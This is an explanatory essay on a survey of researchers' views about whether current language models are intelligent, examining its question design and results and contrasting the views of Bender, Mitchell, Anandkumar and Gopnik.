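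The ants' position also suggests that the criteria did not fully determine respondents' judgments. Reasoning, which the survey defined as logical inference, was relevant for 83% of respondents, but it seems unlikely that so many people chose ants because they reason logically. A criterion can be relevant without being required, and some respondents may have given ants credit for perceiving and acting independently in a changing world.

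### Who called the models intelligent

| Group | Share who called current models intelligent |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 29% |
| Students | 56% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 48% |
| Senior researchers | 23% |
| Cognitive science | 45% |
| Computational social science | 45% |
| AI | 27% |
| Computational linguistics | 14% |

The overall figure depends on how many people from each group answered. If half the respondents had been students and half senior researchers, about 40% would have called the models intelligent. No mix is the correct one, so a single figure for "what researchers think" depends on a choice of weights, much as an average over several abilities does.

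The evidence for a difference between career stages is moderate. If career stage made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about three times in a hundred, and Højer and colleagues made many such comparisons. They found stronger evidence for differences between fields. The survey cannot show what causes either pattern. Career stages may differ because senior researchers remember earlier systems that seemed clever but proved disappointing, or because students use the new ones more.

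Only 16% of respondents, about 48 people, said they aimed to create technology that met their own notion of intelligence. This group was more likely than others to call current models intelligent, while respondents who study or criticise technology's effects on society were more likely to strongly disagree that they are. People may choose their goals because of what they think of the technology, or their goals may affect how they judge it. Most respondents who named AI as their field were sceptical, so they evidently don't equate working on AI with trying to build something intelligent.

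### A yes-or-no question with four answers

Respondents could strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree that current models are intelligent. These options record how firmly someone holds an opinion, not how much intelligence they think a model has, and don't include "unsure" or "somewhat".

Højer and colleagues knew that yes-or-no questions were a problem. They cite Dennett's view that intelligence lies on a spectrum, and de Waal's objection that different kinds of mind do not form a hierarchy. They kept the questions binary partly because of de Waal's objection and partly to keep the survey manageable. This is a reasonable defence, since a scale from 0 to 10 would have assumed that intelligence comes in degrees, just as a yes-or-no question assumes that it is binary.

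Some respondents objected anyway. One wrote that every dimension of intelligence is a matter of degree, with no threshold separating the intelligent from the unintelligent, and thought language models were more intelligent than earlier systems in their breadth of knowledge and command of language. Another described a spectrum centred on humans, and found models hard to place on it because they do not behave much like people. A third thought "intelligence" was not a useful concept for assessing animals or machines. Only 33 people left general comments, so we can't tell how many others would have agreed with these objections.

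The wording could change the result considerably. Suppose two researchers agree about everything a model can do, and both would give it 4 out of 10. If one thinks that anything above 3 deserves the word "intelligent" and the other requires at least 5, the first will agree with the statement and the second will disagree. So although 71% disagreed, most respondents may think that models have some intelligence, or most may think that they have none. The survey also didn't measure how many researchers think that intelligence is all or nothing. Højer and colleagues could have found out by adding an option such as "this has no yes-or-no answer".

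Another question had a similar difficulty. It asked whether future systems using similar technology would meet the respondent's criteria if current systems did not. Taken literally, it did not apply to the 29% who thought current systems were already intelligent. About 40% agreed. If that included all of the 29%, roughly one in six of the remaining respondents expected future systems to meet their criteria. Strong disagreement was 16%, down from 31% for the question about current systems.

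Besides the 303 people who finished the survey, 86 started it but gave up, many just after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suggest that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence. That may explain some of the dropouts, but people also abandon online forms for other reasons, such as boredom.

These answers are also old for this field, because the respondents were judging the models of late 2024. Newer models have since passed many of the tests of novelty, which is a good reason to reconsider for sceptics whose doubts came from poor generalisation, but not for those who share Searle's doubts. The 2025 percentages combine both kinds of sceptic, so we can't use them to estimate what the same people would say today.

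### Surveys that asked something else

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing and received 327 valid responses. According to Højer and colleagues, respondents split evenly on whether generative models trained only on text could be said to "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Comparing this with their own survey, in which 36% listed language understanding as lacking, Højer and colleagues conclude that opinion has changed since 2022.

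The comparison is weak evidence that opinion has changed, though it may well have. Michael and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a statement, while Højer and colleagues asked them to tick what was missing, and people can leave a box unticked without having a firm view. The 2022 question was about models trained only on text, which excludes a product that has also learned from images and from people's ratings. Its term "non-trivial" also sets a low standard, and a respondent in the later survey could have had a much higher one in mind. The two surveys also reached different mixes of fields.

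In 2025 a presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research. Højer and colleagues mention that it found similar scepticism about whether neural approaches would be enough to achieve general-purpose intelligence matching that of humans. This scepticism is about whether a method will reach the human level. Someone can doubt that it will and still think that today's models have a good deal of intelligence. The two surveys therefore don't confirm each other, even though both found researchers sceptical.

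### Four answers to the same interviewer

Interviews can reveal reasons that multiple-choice surveys leave out. Downes observes that most of the five scientists whom the journalist Sara Talpos interviewed for *Undark* in September 2026 treat human and machine intelligence as fundamentally different. He thinks the two are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from what each is made of.

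Antipov reports the positions of Bender, Mitchell, Anandkumar and the psychologist Alison Gopnik. The last column of the table is inferred from each person's criterion.

| Scientist | Criterion | Verdict on current AI | Evidence that should change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | Grasping what words mean | No convincing sign of thought | A system that learned words by using them with people to do things in shared surroundings |
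| Melanie Mitchell | Using knowledge in real physical and social situations | Well behind people in social tasks | Reliable success at unfamiliar practical jobs, including ones that need other people's help |
| Anima Anandkumar | Learning from data and adapting to circumstances | Already intelligent | Broad failure whenever conditions differ from the training data |
| Alison Gopnik | No single ability; exploring is one of several | A cultural technology, not an intelligent agent | A system that chooses its own experiments without a set goal and later uses what it learned |

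Bender's verdict is the hardest to change by testing. She says that when people read coherent text, they automatically assume that someone's thoughts and intentions lie behind it, and supply the meaning from their own knowledge. In an earlier article, Bender (2024) wrote that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". If she is right, neither a chatbot's better conversation nor the impression it makes on survey respondents is better evidence of thought. But a reader's habit of supplying meaning does not show that the text had none. We also assume that thoughts and intentions lie behind letters from friends, and we are usually right. Her case against the models therefore depends on her separate argument that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone.

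In Mitchell's example, ChatGPT explains how to repair a broken dishwasher and says to press the red button to the left of the door, but there are two red buttons. A person would look at the machine, compare it with the instructions and probably work out which button was meant. Mitchell thinks researchers separate reasoning too readily from acting in the world, since human intelligence developed mainly for dealing with surroundings and other people. Someone who can't repair a car can still find a good mechanic, describe the fault and agree on terms.

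The dishwasher example isn't quite fair to the model, because a human expert giving advice over the telephone would have the same trouble with the second button. A fairer test would give the model a picture of the machine, or let both the expert and the model ask questions. Mitchell's mechanic example is better because it requires several abilities at once and has no single correct answer to remember. Her claim is also more modest than Bender's. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, argues that appearing to understand language does not mean a model understands it *as humans do*. That leaves room for some other kind of understanding, and for a gap that could narrow.

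Anandkumar argues that judging AI only by its resemblance to people is too narrow. She cites a weather system she helped to build, which she says can beat traditional forecasts on accuracy as well as speed, and models of atoms and chemical reactions that help researchers design materials and drugs. Her criterion, that a system learns from data and adapts to circumstances, is easy to apply but also easy to meet. An email filter that learns to recognise new kinds of spam meets it. A language model with frozen weights meets it only through its training or through what it can pick up within a single conversation, so someone who takes "learning" to mean continued learning could accept her definition and give a different verdict.

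Gopnik doubts that there is a single ability called intelligence. People use different skills for different problems, and some of these skills interfere with each other. A forager who always returns to the best berry patch she knows will eat well but never find a better one. Small children spend hours dropping things and opening boxes to see what will happen, which teaches them about the world but is a poor way to finish a task. If abilities compete like this, a single score is worse than an arbitrary average, because training a system to improve one ability may weaken another. The conflict need not be permanent, since an adult can explore at the weekend and meet deadlines during the week, and a system might switch between the two as well.

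According to the podcast *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are a new kind of cultural and social technology and should not be thought of as intelligent agents. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) explains the limits of AI partly through the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from a stone and villagers contribute the vegetables and meat that turn it into a meal. By this comparison, the people who wrote the training text and rated the answers supplied the intelligence.

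The comparison works well for a chatbot that explains what many people have already written. It works less well for the Navier–Stokes proof, since nobody had published the final step. Gopnik could reply that people chose the problem and supplied the strategy, which is true, but the same could be said of many doctoral students. The proof is a weaker answer to her point about exploration, because the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI's staff had set. Solving a set problem, even brilliantly, is different from finding things out for their own sake. The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to that kind of exploration, but someone still starts the game and decides what counts as winning.
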